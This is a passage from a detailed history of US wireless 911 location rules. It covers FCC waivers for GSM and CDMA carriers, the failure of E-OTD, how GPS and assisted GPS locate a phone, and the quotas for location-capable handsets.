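### VoiceStream's hybrid method

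VoiceStream, which later became T-Mobile USA, used GSM, the main radio standard in most of the world. GSM served only about 12 percent of digital subscribers in the United States, and location suppliers had concentrated on other standards. Several makers of network equipment told the FCC in 2000 that they had not begun testing with GSM. European trials had recently combined GSM with satellite positioning, but Motorola, Nokia and Ericsson said that the technology was not commercially available or ready to fit into a phone.

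VoiceStream proposed to combine two methods. The first, the network software solution, would immediately give a rough position for every phone. It used signal strengths and timing data that the network already collected. GSM networks measure a phone's distance from its cell site in steps of about 550 metres so that its transmissions arrive on schedule. This distance places the phone on a ring around the site, and signal strengths help narrow down where on the ring it is. The method could work with a single site, although more sites improved it. VoiceStream expected it to locate 67 percent of calls to within 500 to 1,000 metres.

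VoiceStream told the FCC that this would reduce the search area in a typical suburban part of its network from about 14 square kilometres to between a half and one square kilometre. That overstated the improvement. The less accurate end of VoiceStream's own range was a radius of 1,000 metres, which gives a circle of 3.1 square kilometres, so the area would shrink by a factor of about four and a half rather than 14. This was still clearly better than knowing only the cell site, particularly since the nearest site does not always handle the call.

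The second method, Enhanced Observed Time Difference (E-OTD), reversed TDOA by having the phone measure when signals from several cell sites reached it. The time differences again defined hyperbolas. Because GSM sites do not synchronize their transmissions, the carrier also needed receivers at known points to measure the differences between the sites' clocks. The phone needed only new software. Aerial had estimated in 1999 that a hybrid system would cost it $5 million, against $41 million for a network-based solution.

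E-OTD could not at first meet the 50-metre limit for handset-based solutions, which applied because the phones had to change. In September 2000, the FCC granted VoiceStream a waiver, or permission to depart from the rule, on these conditions:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2001 | 50 percent of newly activated phones have E-OTD, accurate to 100 metres for 67 percent of calls and 300 metres for 95 percent |
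| 31 December 2001 | Rough location works throughout the network, accurate to 1,000 metres for 67 percent of calls |
| 31 March 2002 | 100 percent of newly activated phones have E-OTD |
| 1 October 2003 | Newly activated phones are accurate to 50 metres for 67 percent of calls and 150 metres for 95 percent |
| 31 December 2005 | 95 percent of subscribers' phones are location-capable |

VoiceStream also had to report its test results twice a year and switch to another method if E-OTD fell short. The 50-metre requirement covered only phones activated from October 2003, so customers who had bought E-OTD phones earlier could keep using them despite their lower accuracy.

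The quotas for new phones were stricter than the general ones because the FCC thought a software change should be quick. VoiceStream had not promised to reach 100 percent by March 2002. Ericsson, the only major manufacturer whose plans the FCC cited, had said it might have suitable phones towards the end of 2001, probably too late for the first quota. Qualcomm, which sold GPS chips and stood to lose business to E-OTD, argued that the FCC could not grant a waiver that VoiceStream had never formally requested. The FCC replied that it could do so on its own initiative.

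### Why the FCC refused Sprint's version

Sprint's proposal looked similar. Software in its CDMA network would locate every caller more accurately than the cell site's location could, and new software in phones, called AFLT, would improve on that estimate. Sprint said most of the phones it sold would have AFLT by October 2001. Customers who wanted more accuracy could buy a phone with GPS when one became available.

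The FCC refused in the same order, mainly because Sprint had supplied test results but would not commit to any level of accuracy. Sprint had also given no date for meeting the handset standard. If few customers chose GPS phones, call centres might receive inaccurate locations indefinitely. The FCC wrote that its rules did not treat accuracy as "a product of customer choice". APCO had called the technology vague and untested.

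Sprint also needed an exception less than VoiceStream did. Qualcomm expected to deliver CDMA chips with GPS in early 2001, and the FCC had just relaxed the schedule for location-capable phones. The different outcomes therefore made some sense, even though neither company had shown that its software could achieve 50-metre accuracy. The FCC could enforce the numbers and dates VoiceStream had committed to, but the commitment was not evidence that the technology would meet them.

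### The failure of E-OTD

Two larger carriers, AT&T Wireless and Cingular, chose E-OTD for the GSM networks they were about to build, and received similar waivers in October 2001. The FCC's *Request for Waiver by AT&T Wireless Services, Inc* (2001) explains that E-OTD was already part of the GSM standard, so AT&T expected manufacturers to include it in all their GSM phones. Because the network was new, every phone on it could have the software from the first day, with no older phones to replace.

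APCO and NENA objected that nobody could be sure E-OTD would ever reach 50 metres, and that AT&T had not shown it could change to another method immediately if E-OTD failed. The best field results in the order came from VoiceStream's trials in Houston, where 67 percent of calls were within 75 to 80 metres, so the error still had to fall by about a third to reach 50. The FCC relied on the companies' expectation that better software, more cell sites and newer networks would achieve this within two years. Some suppliers had recently announced network-based systems for GSM, but the FCC had seen no clear evidence that anyone had tested them in a working network.

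VoiceStream soon fell behind on phones. In December 2001 it asked to postpone the 100 percent quota from March 2002 to the end of June 2003. The FCC dismissed an amended version of the request a year later. By then VoiceStream had taken the name T-Mobile, and the other two carriers were giving up on E-OTD. Cingular stopped shipments of E-OTD equipment because it doubted the system could meet the accuracy requirement in rural areas, according to Phone Scoop's *Cingular Rethinks E-OTD for E-911* (2002). Days later, Phone Scoop's *AT&T To Switch E-911 Technology* (2002) reported that E-OTD was failing AT&T's tests and that the carrier planned to use TDOA.

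T-Mobile also dropped E-OTD in March 2003. Phone Scoop's *T-Mobile Ditches E-OTD, Joins TDOA Camp for E-911* (2003) reported that the company feared manufacturers would no longer support the technology properly once its two larger users had left. Network-based location for GSM had advanced by then. TruePosition had announced a successful test with Cingular in the Houston area, and the standards body 3GPP had published its *Feasibility Study on Uplink TDOA in GSM and GPRS* (2002).

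Accounts differ on whether E-OTD met the FCC's accuracy requirements. Cambridge Positioning Systems, the British company that developed it, announced that a T-Mobile filing had confirmed that it met those for 2002, but according to RCR Wireless News' *T-Mobile agrees to $1.1 million fine for missing E911 deadlines*, it never met the FCC's benchmarks. The 2002 requirement was only 100 metres, and the Houston results suggest E-OTD could meet it where cell sites were dense; Cingular's doubts were about rural areas. All three carriers gave up on E-OTD before the 50-metre requirement took effect in October 2003, and none of these sources reports that E-OTD met it.

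T-Mobile settled with the FCC in July 2003. Besides a payment, the FCC's *In the Matter of T-Mobile USA, Inc* (2003) required it to install a network-based location system at 1,000 cell sites within nine months, at 4,000 within 13, and at up to 8,000 within 19 if call centres' requests made it necessary. Missing a deadline would cost $450,000 the first time, $900,000 the second and $1.8 million each time after. Cingular had accepted a similar plan a month earlier in the FCC's *In the Matter of Cingular Wireless LLC* (2003), which allowed only four months for the first 1,000 sites.

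Both carriers relied on their suppliers' assurances that the new system would be accurate enough, and T-Mobile did not expect to finish validating it on its own network until the end of 2003. The system they had replaced was also unproven, but this time the FCC could count the cell sites and charge the carriers for each missed deadline.

The switch also relaxed the accuracy requirement. With E-OTD, new phones would have had to meet a 50-metre limit from October 2003, but a network-based solution had to be accurate only to within 100 metres. GSM carriers no longer had to sell location-capable phones, so the rule now led them to install equipment at cell sites. Even if E-OTD had succeeded, it would have added software to phones but no hardware.

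### Blending in the newer phones

Under the 2010 county standard, carriers that located callers from the network could blend those results with results from phones that had assisted GPS (A-GPS). An A-GPS phone measures satellite signals with help from the network. The eCFR requires carriers to weight the two sets of results by the shares of their subscribers with and without A-GPS phones, and to compare the combined result with the network standard.

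In their proposal, APCO, NENA and AT&T used the example of a carrier with A-GPS in 60 percent of its phones. Suppose that in one county 90 percent of test calls from A-GPS phones fall within 100 metres, but only 55 percent of those from other phones do:

(0.60 × 90) + (0.40 × 55) = 54 + 22 = 76 percent

The carrier passes the 67 percent test, which it would fail with the network-based solution alone. At these success rates, it needs A-GPS in slightly more than a third of its phones to pass. It could therefore comply by selling newer phones, without improving its cell sites. Callers with older phones would still have a 45 percent chance of being located more than 100 metres from their actual position. The weighting is also accurate only if owners of old and new phones call 911 equally often.

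T-Mobile persuaded the FCC to allow blending from the first deadline, in January 2012. From the January 2016 deadline, a carrier could leave out the network results entirely if enough of its subscribers had A-GPS phones. APCO, NENA and AT&T had proposed a minimum of 95 percent across the network. The FCC lowered it to 85 percent at T-Mobile's request, because customers on cheaper plans were slower to buy 3G phones with A-GPS. A carrier with a smaller share can still use handset results alone in a given county if it offers free A-GPS phones to its subscribers there. The carrier only has to make the offer, so the county's score excludes customers who keep their old phones.

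Polaris Wireless, a location supplier that favoured hybrid systems, warned in 2008 that the proposals would push even network-based carriers towards handset-based technology. Polaris had a commercial interest, but its prediction was sound. In 2011, T-Mobile described the 2010 rule as a path from network-based solutions to A-GPS.

### The 2011 order

In July 2011, the FCC decided that all carriers should eventually meet the handset standard. The FCC's *Interconnected VoIP Service; Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2011) applies that standard immediately to any new, separate network launched after the order took effect on 28 November 2011, but not to expansions or upgrades of existing networks. The owner of a new network may still locate callers from its cell sites, but must locate 67 percent of calls to within 50 metres. The FCC considered this technologically neutral because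 carriers could choose the method, but the rule removed the allowance that had made network-based solutions attractive.

For existing networks, the FCC decided to end the separate standard sometime after the eight-year timetable ran out in January 2019. Verizon Wireless and the 911 supplier Intrado supported a single standard, arguing that two standards treated wireless users unequally. AT&T, Sprint Nextel and T-Mobile said an immediate change was not feasible, and T-Mobile warned against making carriers replace customers' phones a second time. The Telecommunications Industry Association thought a single standard would encourage companies to do no more than meet the requirement.

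The FCC chose to wait because it expected the remaining cost of meeting the handset standard after 2019 to be minimal. Almost all 2G and 3G phones that manufacturers shipped in 2010 contained GPS chips. The spread of GPS was a strong argument for delay, but it also meant that the order would follow a change in phones that was already well under way.

The distinction between the two kinds of solution was also becoming less clear. Sprint was combining GPS phones with network-based components, and Verizon Wireless used AFLT both with A-GPS and alone. The software that the FCC had rejected in 2000 as Sprint's main solution now supplemented satellite positioning and served as a fallback.

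Ford's *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service* reported at the time that the FCC had left the end date for a later decision. In August 2026, the eCFR still contained the network standard of 100 and 300 metres and gave no end date for it.

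## Locating a caller with the phone, and the quotas for new phones

A phone that receives satellite signals can be located without three cell sites nearby. The US government's Global Positioning System (GPS) covers remote highways as well as suburbs, so it suited the places where network-based solutions were weakest. But it required new phones, and the 1996 rule made no allowance for a solution that would reach customers only as they got them.

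### How a satellite fix works

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and calculates the distance from the delay, which is about 67 milliseconds for a satellite directly overhead. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but a phone has a cheap quartz one. If the phone's clock is wrong by a microsecond, every distance is wrong by 300 metres. Because this error is the same for all satellites, the receiver can treat it as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates, as Inside GNSS's *Coarse Time Positioning* explains. It therefore needs four satellites, each of which gives one equation:

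ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c × b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the phone's position, b is the phone's clock error, and c is the speed of light.

Before it can measure the satellites' signals, the receiver has to find them, and they are weaker than the background noise when they reach the ground. Each satellite repeats its own code of 1,023 elements every millisecond. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it a little at a time until it lines up with the signal. It also has to find the right frequency, because the satellite's motion shifts the signal up or down by as much as about 5 kilohertz. With steps of half an element and 500 hertz, the receiver has 2,046 × 20, or about 41,000, combinations to try for each satellite. At one combination per millisecond, this would take 41 seconds.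 Receivers in the 1990s tried several combinations at once, but they also had to allow for errors in their own quartz oscillators, which widened the search.

The receiver must then read the data in the signal, which arrive at only 50 bits per second. Reading the time takes six seconds under good conditions, according to Inside GNSS. Reading the details of the satellite's orbit takes at least 18 seconds, and a receiver that misses part of them has to wait half a minute for the next broadcast. The FCC's testing guidelines allowed 30 seconds from the start of the call. A phone that had kept its receiver off to save the battery could easily run out of time, even outdoors.

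Trees, car roofs and walls made the problem worse by weakening the signal. A receiver can detect a faint code by adding up many repetitions, but it has only 20 milliseconds to read each bit of data. A signal can therefore be strong enough to measure but too weak to read. In 1999, engineers generally put the lower limit for reading the time from the signal at −142 dBm, according to the trade magazine GPS World. That is about a sixteenth of the signal's strength under an open sky, and a phone deep inside a building receives much less.

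### How the network helps

Assisted GPS (A-GPS) moves most of this work out of the phone. Djuknic and Richton's *Geolocation and Assisted GPS* describes a system with a partial GPS receiver in the phone and a server with a reference receiver, connected by the carrier's network. The server's receiver tracks the same satellites as the phone, but it has a clear view of the sky and never has to search for them without prior data.

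When someone calls 911, the carrier knows which cell site is handling the call, and therefore where the phone is to within a few kilometres. From this rough position, the server calculates which satellites are above the horizon, how much each one's motion shifts its signal's frequency, and which part of its code should be arriving. The network sends these predictions to the phone. SnapTrack's patent on one part of this method, *GPS receiver utilizing a communication link* (Krasner, 2001), describes using an approximate location from the cellular system to estimate the frequency shifts, so that the receiver finds the signals faster.

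The phone now has a much smaller search. Suppose the errors in the rough position and in the phone's time together total no more than 3 kilometres in either direction. One element of the code is about 293 metres long, so the phone has to try about 41 half-element steps instead of 2,046. If it also has to try only two frequencies instead of 20, the number of combinations falls from about 41,000 to 82. The phone can then finish the search about 500 times faster, or spend about 500 times as long on each combination and detect much fainter signals.

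The phone doesn't have to read the satellites' orbits, because the server has already done so. The exact time is harder to supply on some networks. CDMA phones knew it to within microseconds because carriers synchronised their cell sites to GPS time, which GSM carriers did not do. A satellite's distance from the phone can change by up to about 800 metres in a second, so a time error of even one second could ruin the position. GPS World describes one solution, which is to treat the time as another unknown in the equations. The phone then needs a fifth satellite, but it can get a position within one to three seconds without reading the time from any of them.

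Either the server or the phone can do the final calculation of the caller's position. If the server does it, the phone only has to send back its measurements and can be simpler. If the phone does it, the network also has to send it the satellites' orbits. GPS World reports that phones calculating their own position are somewhat more accurate and respond somewhat faster.

Djuknic and Richton considered A-GPS better in accuracy, availability and coverage than either a stand-alone receiver or a network-based system, at a reasonable cost. They worked at Bell Laboratories, part of Lucent, which sold equipment to carriers, so they had a commercial interest in the subject. The technical case for A-GPS was still strong, although A-GPS needed some signal from several satellites and could not locate a caller in a deep basement.

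### The King County trial

The field result that the FCC cited most prominently came from a simpler system, phones with stand-alone GPS. Integrated Data Communications tested them in King County, Washington, between June and November 1998, in cooperation with the county's 911 office. The phones located 74 percent of calls to within 45.7 metres (150 feet). The company tested four kinds of network, two analogue and two digital, and said that newer GPS chips would improve the results. By late 1999, the chip maker SiRF was selling more advanced chips.

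When the FCC set its limits for handset-based solutions in 1999, it chose 50 metres for 67 percent of calls, slightly easier than the King County result. It also relied on figures from Lucent and on a SnapTrack trial in Denver. The King County figure was reasonable evidence for the 50-metre limit, especially since the government was still deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, and the FCC expected accuracy to improve further for some systems. But the figure was not evidence for the other half of the standard, 150 metres for 95 percent of calls, which depends on accuracy in the worst places.

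BellSouth and Motorola raised this problem in 2000, citing streets between tall buildings and calls from indoors. The FCC replied that its standard already left out the worst 5 percent of calls, and that nobody had shown that difficult places accounted for that many. It cited VoiceStream's data from five large markets, where between 1 and 6 percent of wireless 911 calls came from urban areas of all kinds. These data were weak support because the range went above 5 percent, and because a phone can also fail to find its location under trees or inside a suburban house.

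### Why the 1996 rule excluded phones

The 1996 rule required carriers to report "the location of all 911 calls" to an average accuracy of 125 metres. NTIA (1999), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, quoted this wording in a letter to the FCC. A carrier could install equipment at its cell sites by October 2001, but it could not replace every customer's phone by then.

A carrier relying on GPS phones could not meet even the looser version of the rule, which required accuracy within 125 metres in 67 percent of cases. If 40 percent of calls on the compliance date came from GPS phones, and all of those phones were accurate, the carrier would still locate little more than 40 percent of calls within 125 metres. The FCC later acknowledged that the rule "effectively precludes" a handset-based approach. It had not intended this, because it had expected carriers to locate callers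 with their networks.

By 1999, two common objections to GPS phones had weakened. GPS chips had become much cheaper, and people replaced their phones often enough that carriers might not need to refit old ones, according to the legal commentary FindLaw's *GPS Update*. The FCC had indicated in December 1997 that it would consider a gradual introduction. A year later, it said a carrier might offer significantly better accuracy or an earlier start in return.

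SnapTrack supported this trade-off. Its vice president Ellen Kirk told RCR Wireless, in *FCC MANDATE SHOULD MOTIVATE E911 SOLUTIONS PROVIDERS*, that GPS phones would reach only some customers in 2001 but nearly 90 percent of the population by 2004, with high precision. Kirk also wanted GPS in all new phones. SnapTrack would have profited from such a requirement, but she was right that a network relying on GPS phones could not locate a customer with an ordinary phone.

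Suppliers of network-based location systems were furious that the FCC might waive the 2001 deadline for carriers that chose to locate callers with the phone, and they took the dispute to Congress. At one hearing, lawmakers questioned the FCC and the trade association CTIA about the possible waivers. Someone had stapled the same questions to copies of the written testimony of TruePosition's vice president, Michael Amarosa, according to RCR Wireless' *INDUSTRY, FCC CAUGHT IN MIDDLE OF E911 VENDOR BATTLE*.

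### The 1999 bargain

Two days before the FCC voted, NTIA urged it to allow network-based solutions, handset-based solutions or a combination, but to keep to the original timetable. NTIA argued that competition would speed up the work, and that handset-based solutions might help sooner in rural areas with only one cell site. APCO had already proposed a schedule. Gregson (1999) reported in *FCC TO CONSIDER E911, SPECTRUM CAPS AT MEETING* that APCO wanted carriers to start selling location-capable phones in January 2001, include location capability in 80 percent of the phones they supplied by the end of that year, and have it in every phone on their systems by the end of 2005.

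On 15 September 1999, the FCC allowed carriers that chose handset-based solutions to introduce them gradually if they met tighter accuracy limits. These carriers also had to start selling location-capable phones in March 2001, seven months before Phase II began, whether or not any call centre had asked for location data. At least half of newly activated phones had to be location-capable by 1 October 2001, and 95 percent of new digital phones a year later.

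To reduce harm during the transition, the FCC also required the phones to follow industry standards that let other carriers locate them, so that customers could roam between networks that used handset-based solutions.

The FCC left the choice of hardware or software to the carrier and did not require GPS. But most of the evidence for the 50-metre limit came from GPS, and many GPS companies saw the stricter standard as recognition of what their technology could do.

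### Whether unequal standards can be neutral

Two trade associations, CTIA and PCIA, supported Aerial Communications' objection to the unequal accuracy limits. Their argument has some force from a caller's point of view, because an ambulance crew 90 metres away faces the same search whether the error came from a phone or a cell site. The rule allowed an error that large on most calls located by a network-based system, but not on most calls located by a handset-based one. PCIA also questioned whether the FCC had relied too heavily on companies that sold GPS.

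The FCC replied that a rule can look neutral and still exclude a technology, as its own 1996 rule had done. It added that public safety depended on a system's accuracy, but also on how soon it worked, how many callers it covered, how reliable it was and what it cost.

This was a good answer to the claim that equal treatment requires the same numbers for both technologies. Any deadline favours the technologies that can meet it, and the single date in the 1996 rule had favoured networks more than any difference in accuracy limits. But the FCC had no measure of how much extra accuracy would make up for a year's delay. It based the 50-metre limit on what trials suggested phones could achieve, and callers with old phones gained nothing from the better accuracy of new ones. The two standards let the technologies compete, though not on precisely equal terms.

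The revision also helped network suppliers by extending the limit for covering a whole area with their equipment from six months to 18. The FCC expected that the duty to help locate older phones would further increase demand for network-based equipment.

### The manufacturers ask for more time

The quotas applied to carriers, but carriers bought their phones from manufacturers. Nokia and Motorola petitioned the FCC to slow the schedule, arguing that it would strain their design and production resources without a tangible benefit to the public. They doubted they could make and test enough phones in time, and said the FCC's delay in issuing its testing guidelines had slowed their work.

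Their first proposal would have postponed the 50 percent quota by a year, to October 2002, and the 95 percent quota by two years, to October 2004. In May 2000, they and Ericsson asked for much more, including that sales begin 18 months after carriers reported their choice of technology to the FCC. Those reports were then due in October 2000, so sales would have begun in April 2002.

| Step | FCC, 1999 | Manufacturers, May 2000 | FCC, September 2000 |
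|---|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 1 March 2001 | 1 April 2002 | 1 October 2001 |
| 25 percent of new phones | | 1 April 2003 | 31 December 2001 |
| 50 percent of new phones | 1 October 2001 | 1 April 2004 | 30 June 2002 |
| Last quota for new phones | 95 percent of digital phones by 1 October 2002 | 100 percent by 1 April 2005 | 100 percent of digital phones by 31 December 2002 |

Five carriers, including AT&T Wireless and Nextel, supported a delay. APCO and the other public safety groups opposed it, as did KSI, a location company. SnapTrack had first called the 95 percent quota unrealistic, but after Qualcomm bought it, the two companies said that the technology was available and that only very minor changes were needed.

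The FCC allowed only a short delay, writing that manufacturers had known about the October 2001 date since 1996. That argument was unfair for GPS phones, because until 1999 the rule had excluded them as a way to comply. The FCC had a better argument in its December 1997 statement, but there it had promised only to consider proposals. Manufacturers got a firm schedule for location-capable phones only two years before Phase II began.

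Other arguments for refusing a long delay were stronger. The manufacturers' schedule would have left many callers without accurate location for years, while the number of wireless 911 calls kept growing. It would also have penalised companies that had prepared for the original date, including suppliers of network-based solutions. The FCC thought such an extension would decisively favour phone-based solutions. Sprint had argued that customers would pay high prices for the first GPS phones, and other comments suggested that prices would fall if the FCC waited. The FCC answered that prices would fall quickly only once manufacturers sold large numbers.

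The FCC said that its new schedule resembled APCO's proposal. The end dates were similar, and carriers now had until the end of 2005 to make 95 percent of all phones in use location-capable. But the FCC required only 25 percent of new phones to be location-capable by the end of 2001, while APCO had proposed 80 percent.

### What counted towards the quotas

The 25 and 50 percent quotas covered all newly activated phones, while the 100 percent quota covered only digital ones. A phone counted only when its first buyer activated it, so refurbished phones and old phones that customers took to a new carrier did not count. If a carrier activated 10,000 new phones and another 2,000 customers brought their own, 2,500 of the new phones had to be location-capable to meet the 25 percent quota.

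A carrier could also count a separate GPS attachment that it sold to an existing subscriber, but not one that it only offered. It could meet the October 2001 date for starting sales with a single location-capable model, in any quantity. At least one supplier already advertised a GPS phone that sent its position to call centres.

The FCC raised the last quota from 95 to 100 percent because new digital phones might stay in use for a long time, and each one without location capability would make full coverage harder. It admitted that the two earlier quotas might be difficult to measure and said it would consider whether the carrier's method was reasonable.

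### Why the quotas became nationwide

Under the 1999 rule, a call centre's request triggered a stricter quota in its area. Within six months, or by October 2001 if that was later, every new phone the carrier activated there had to be location-capable. This concentrated location-capable phones where dispatchers could use the data.

Sprint said this would not work for a national carrier, which would have to track requests from thousands of call centres, match each one to customers' billing addresses, and keep every shop and dealer informed. It said the only sure way to comply would be to sell nothing but GPS phones from October 2001.

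The FCC agreed that the system would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to run. It would also confuse customers, who might not understand why the phones a shop could sell them depended on where they lived. In September 2000 the FCC abolished the local quotas and kept the national ones. A call centre's request still determined when a carrier had to start sending positions.

In areas whose call centres were ready for Phase II in October 2001, this postponed the 100 percent quota by almost 15 months. The FCC expected customer demand to offset some of the delay, because people would be more willing to pay for a location-capable phone where the local call centre could use it. It offered little evidence for this beyond surveys in which people named safety as a reason for owning a phone. In the same order, it refused to let Sprint make accuracy depend on which phones customers chose to buy.

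Elsewhere, the change meant that carriers had to sell location-capable phones to people whose call centres might not use the data for years. Those customers helped pay for hardware that didn't help locate them when they called 911 at home. But the hardware could help when they travelled to areas where call centres used the data, and many suitable phones would already be in use when other call centres became ready. National quotas also fit the way carriers bought phones. Sprint's objection suggests that even the local quotas might have led large carriers to sell GPS phones everywhere.

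### How a duty on carriers reached the phone's chips

The FCC concluded from the manufacturers' filings that Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson did not plan to develop GPS phones until carriers placed firm orders, and might then need 18 months to deliver the first ones. Carriers could not easily order a phone that nobody had developed. They had to report their plans to the FCC by November 2000, but could change them afterwards as long as they told the agency within 30 days. A manufacturer that relied on such a report might therefore design a phone for a carrier that then chose a network-based solution.

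United States Cellular, a largely rural carrier, asked two suppliers about location-capable phones. Ericsson said the FCC's timetable would be very difficult to meet, and Audiovox said it would have no such phones before October 2001. The FCC answered that sales now didn't have to begin until October, that significant quantities weren't due until December, and that other manufacturers might deliver sooner.

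Qualcomm supplied manufacturers with the chipsets that handled a CDMA phone's radio link, so it could add GPS to a component they already had to buy. It told the FCC that its MSM3300 chipset, which included GPS, would be available in commercial quantities by the first quarter of 2001, and the more advanced MSM5100 in the third quarter. Through SnapTrack, it also owned technology for the network's part in locating a phone. Manufacturers that used these chipsets did not have to design a GPS receiver, though they still had to fit an antenna and test the phone.

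The rule named no technology, but the FCC took Qualcomm's production schedule for its chipsets into account when it set the new dates. It cited the schedule as a reason why March 2001 might be too early to start sales, and noted that manufacturers using the chipsets would benefit from the extra time. For GSM and TDMA phones, Qualcomm said another supplier intended to have a chipset with GPS ready in time for phones in the third quarter of 2001, but the FCC noted that Qualcomm had provided no evidence.

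Qualcomm also asked the FCC to treat a carrier as compliant if it had ordered enough location-capable phones in time, so that carriers would answer only for what they controlled. The FCC refused because manufacturers were "not directly subject" to the Phase II rules, so nothing would make them deliver on schedule. Qualcomm suggested that carriers could report any delays, but the FCC replied that a report would not make the phones available. If orders had counted as compliance, carriers could have complied indefinitely while customers kept buying phones without location capability. The FCC promised only to treat timely orders as a sign of good faith when it considered waivers and penalties.

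The refusal made sense under the existing rules, but the FCC had written those rules. It had dropped the idea of handset requirements in 1996 and did not return to it when it allowed handset-based solutions three years later. It did regulate phones directly in a separate 911 rule, which required new analogue phones to have features that helped emergency calls get through. FCC records show that Nokia itself asked for a waiver in December 1999. For Phase II, the FCC could have required manufacturers to make new phones locatable from a certain date and let them choose the technology. This would have made carriers less dependent on their suppliers, but it would also have put location hardware in phones for networks that did not need it.

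The indirect route gave component makers a reason to invest. Every carrier that chose a handset-based solution needed the same kind of phone by the same dates, so Qualcomm and SiRF could expect demand before any single carrier had placed a large order. The FCC estimated in 1999 that as many as 20 small companies were also developing location technology. The effect was clearest on CDMA networks, where phones already had precise time and the main chipset supplier sold GPS. Sprint had wanted to rely mainly on software in 2000, but committed to A-GPS a year later. The plan the FCC approved in October 2001 required Sprint to have one A-GPS model on sale from the first of that month.

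A carrier could start sales with one model, but it needed a range of phones at different prices to fill the quotas. The manufacturers risked no FCC penalty if they were late. A carrier could threaten to buy from another manufacturer, but that was of little use if all the major ones were behind. It could also switch to a network-based solution, which meant paying for equipment at its cell sites, or ask the FCC for more time. By 2003, the FCC noted, most carriers with handset-based solutions had received waivers of the quota deadlines.

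## Waivers and the missed deadline of October 2001

In 1996, the FCC accepted that some carriers might be unable to start Phase II on time, and planned to handle them through individual waivers. VoiceStream received a waiver for E-OTD in 2000, and by the summer of 2001 the other five nationwide carriers had also requested waivers.

### The waiver test of 2000

The FCC may waive any of its rules for good cause. The courts require special circumstances that justify departing from the rule, and a result that serves the public interest. In September 2000, the FCC explained how this standard applied to Phase II. A waiver request had to be "specific, focused and limited in scope", with a clear path to full compliance. The carrier had to list the solutions it had considered and explain why none of them could meet the rules. It also had to document the steps it had already taken, such as choosing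 a supplier and ordering equipment in time.

A carrier whose preferred solution was late or inaccurate had to use another that complied. If none complied, it had to use the one that came closest. While waiting for GPS phones, for example, a carrier might have to send the best position its network could calculate.

The FCC wanted to rule out what it called a "minimalist approach", in which a carrier runs some trials, decides they don't prove the technology will work in every situation, and installs nothing. This was a real danger, because no location technology works everywhere and a carrier saves money for as long as it keeps looking for faults. Under the FCC's waiver test, a bad trial could justify changing technology but not stopping deployment. Filing a waiver request did not suspend the deadline. In the same order, the FCC applied the test to United States Cellular's request to extend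 every Phase II deadline for rural carriers until location-capable phones were widely available, and refused it.

The test's weak point was its requirement of a clear path to compliance, which depended on forecasts by carriers and their suppliers. VoiceStream had offered precise dates and accuracy figures for E-OTD, but the technology still failed.

### The five orders of October 2001

The FCC adopted orders for the five carriers on 2 October 2001, the day after the Phase II deadline. The table draws on the FCC's order for AT&T Wireless, its *Request for Waiver by Verizon Wireless* (2001) and its *Request for Waiver by Cingular Wireless LLC* (2001). The dates for Nextel and Sprint come from the FCC's *Request for a Limited and Temporary Rule Waiver by Sprint Corporation* (2003). Percentages are shares of newly activated phones.

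| Carrier | Technology | Reason for delay | New dates | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nextel | Handset-based | Relied on a single equipment supplier | First phone 1 October 2002; 100 percent by 1 December 2004 | Quarterly reports; referral to enforcement for missed dates |
| Sprint | A-GPS | Lucent and Nortel switches still needed upgrades | First phone 1 October 2001 (unchanged); 25 percent by 31 July 2002; 100 percent by 31 December 2002 (unchanged) | The same, and switch upgrades by August 2002 |
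| Verizon Wireless | A-GPS with AFLT | Dropped its network-based solution after disappointing trials | First phone 31 December 2001; 25 percent by 31 July 2002; 50 percent by 31 March 2003; 100 percent by 31 December 2003 | The same, and interim network-based location in five counties by April 2002 |
| AT&T Wireless (GSM network) | E-OTD | E-OTD not yet accurate to 50 metres | All GSM phones from launch; 100-metre accuracy at first, 50 metres from 1 October 2003 | The same, and another method if E-OTD fell short |
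| Cingular (GSM network) | E-OTD | No GPS phones or fully tested network-based solution for GSM in time | First phone 1 October 2001; 25 percent by 31 December 2001; 100 percent by 30 September 2002; 50 metres from 1 October 2003 | The same as AT&T, and rough location for all phones by June 2002 |

None of the carriers asked to change the 95 percent requirement for the end of 2005.

Applying the test to Verizon required considerable judgement. The carrier told the FCC in November 2000 that it would locate callers from its network, but changed its plan in July 2001, about ten weeks before the deadline. The FCC noted that Verizon might have met a faster schedule if it had chosen sooner. It still gave Verizon a year longer than Sprint to reach 100 percent, because Verizon had about 27.5 million subscribers to Sprint's 9.5 million and needed phones that worked on three combinations of frequency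 and radio standard, which fewer manufacturers made.

The FCC was stricter about Verizon's older customers. About 35 percent of them had phones that worked only on the analogue network, and Verizon had offered no plan for the areas where it had no digital service. The FCC ordered Verizon to install a network-based solution or upgrade to a digital network with Phase II wherever analogue-only service covered more than half of a call centre's area and the centre had made a valid request.

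The waivers for AT&T and Cingular covered only their GSM networks. AT&T was still building its network, and only about 12 percent of Cingular's subscribers used GSM in March 2001. Most of the two carriers' customers were on TDMA networks, for which AT&T had proposed a method accurate to about 250 metres for 67 percent of calls. That was two and a half times the limit for network-based solutions. AT&T withdrew the proposal on 17 September 2001, after public safety groups and location suppliers objected. Cingular had filed a new TDMA plan on 30 August. The FCC had no time to consider either plan before the deadline, so it left both cases to its Enforcement Bureau.

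Three days before the deadline, Cingular wrote that it could not meet the first date in its own proposal. The FCC kept the date and also referred this failure to the bureau for investigation.

The new quotas were easier to meet than they look, because the FCC let carriers measure compliance over the period after each quota took effect. Sprint's 25 percent quota took effect on 31 July 2002, but Sprint could meet it with its average for the rest of the year. According to the FCC, only 22 percent of the new phones Sprint activated in the third quarter had GPS. The share rose to 50 percent in the fourth quarter, which brought the average well above the quota.

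### Who answered for a late supplier

Every three months, each carrier had to report its progress and list the requests it had received from call centres. An officer or director had to swear that the report was true. The public safety groups received copies, and the FCC posted the information on its website. Each date and each report was a separate condition with the force of a rule.

A carrier that missed a date would be "deemed noncompliant" and referred to the Enforcement Bureau. Blaming a supplier would not excuse the carrier, although the FCC might reduce the penalty if the carrier had made "concrete and timely" efforts. Cingular, Nextel and Verizon objected that this was strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and that it prejudged any future request for more time.

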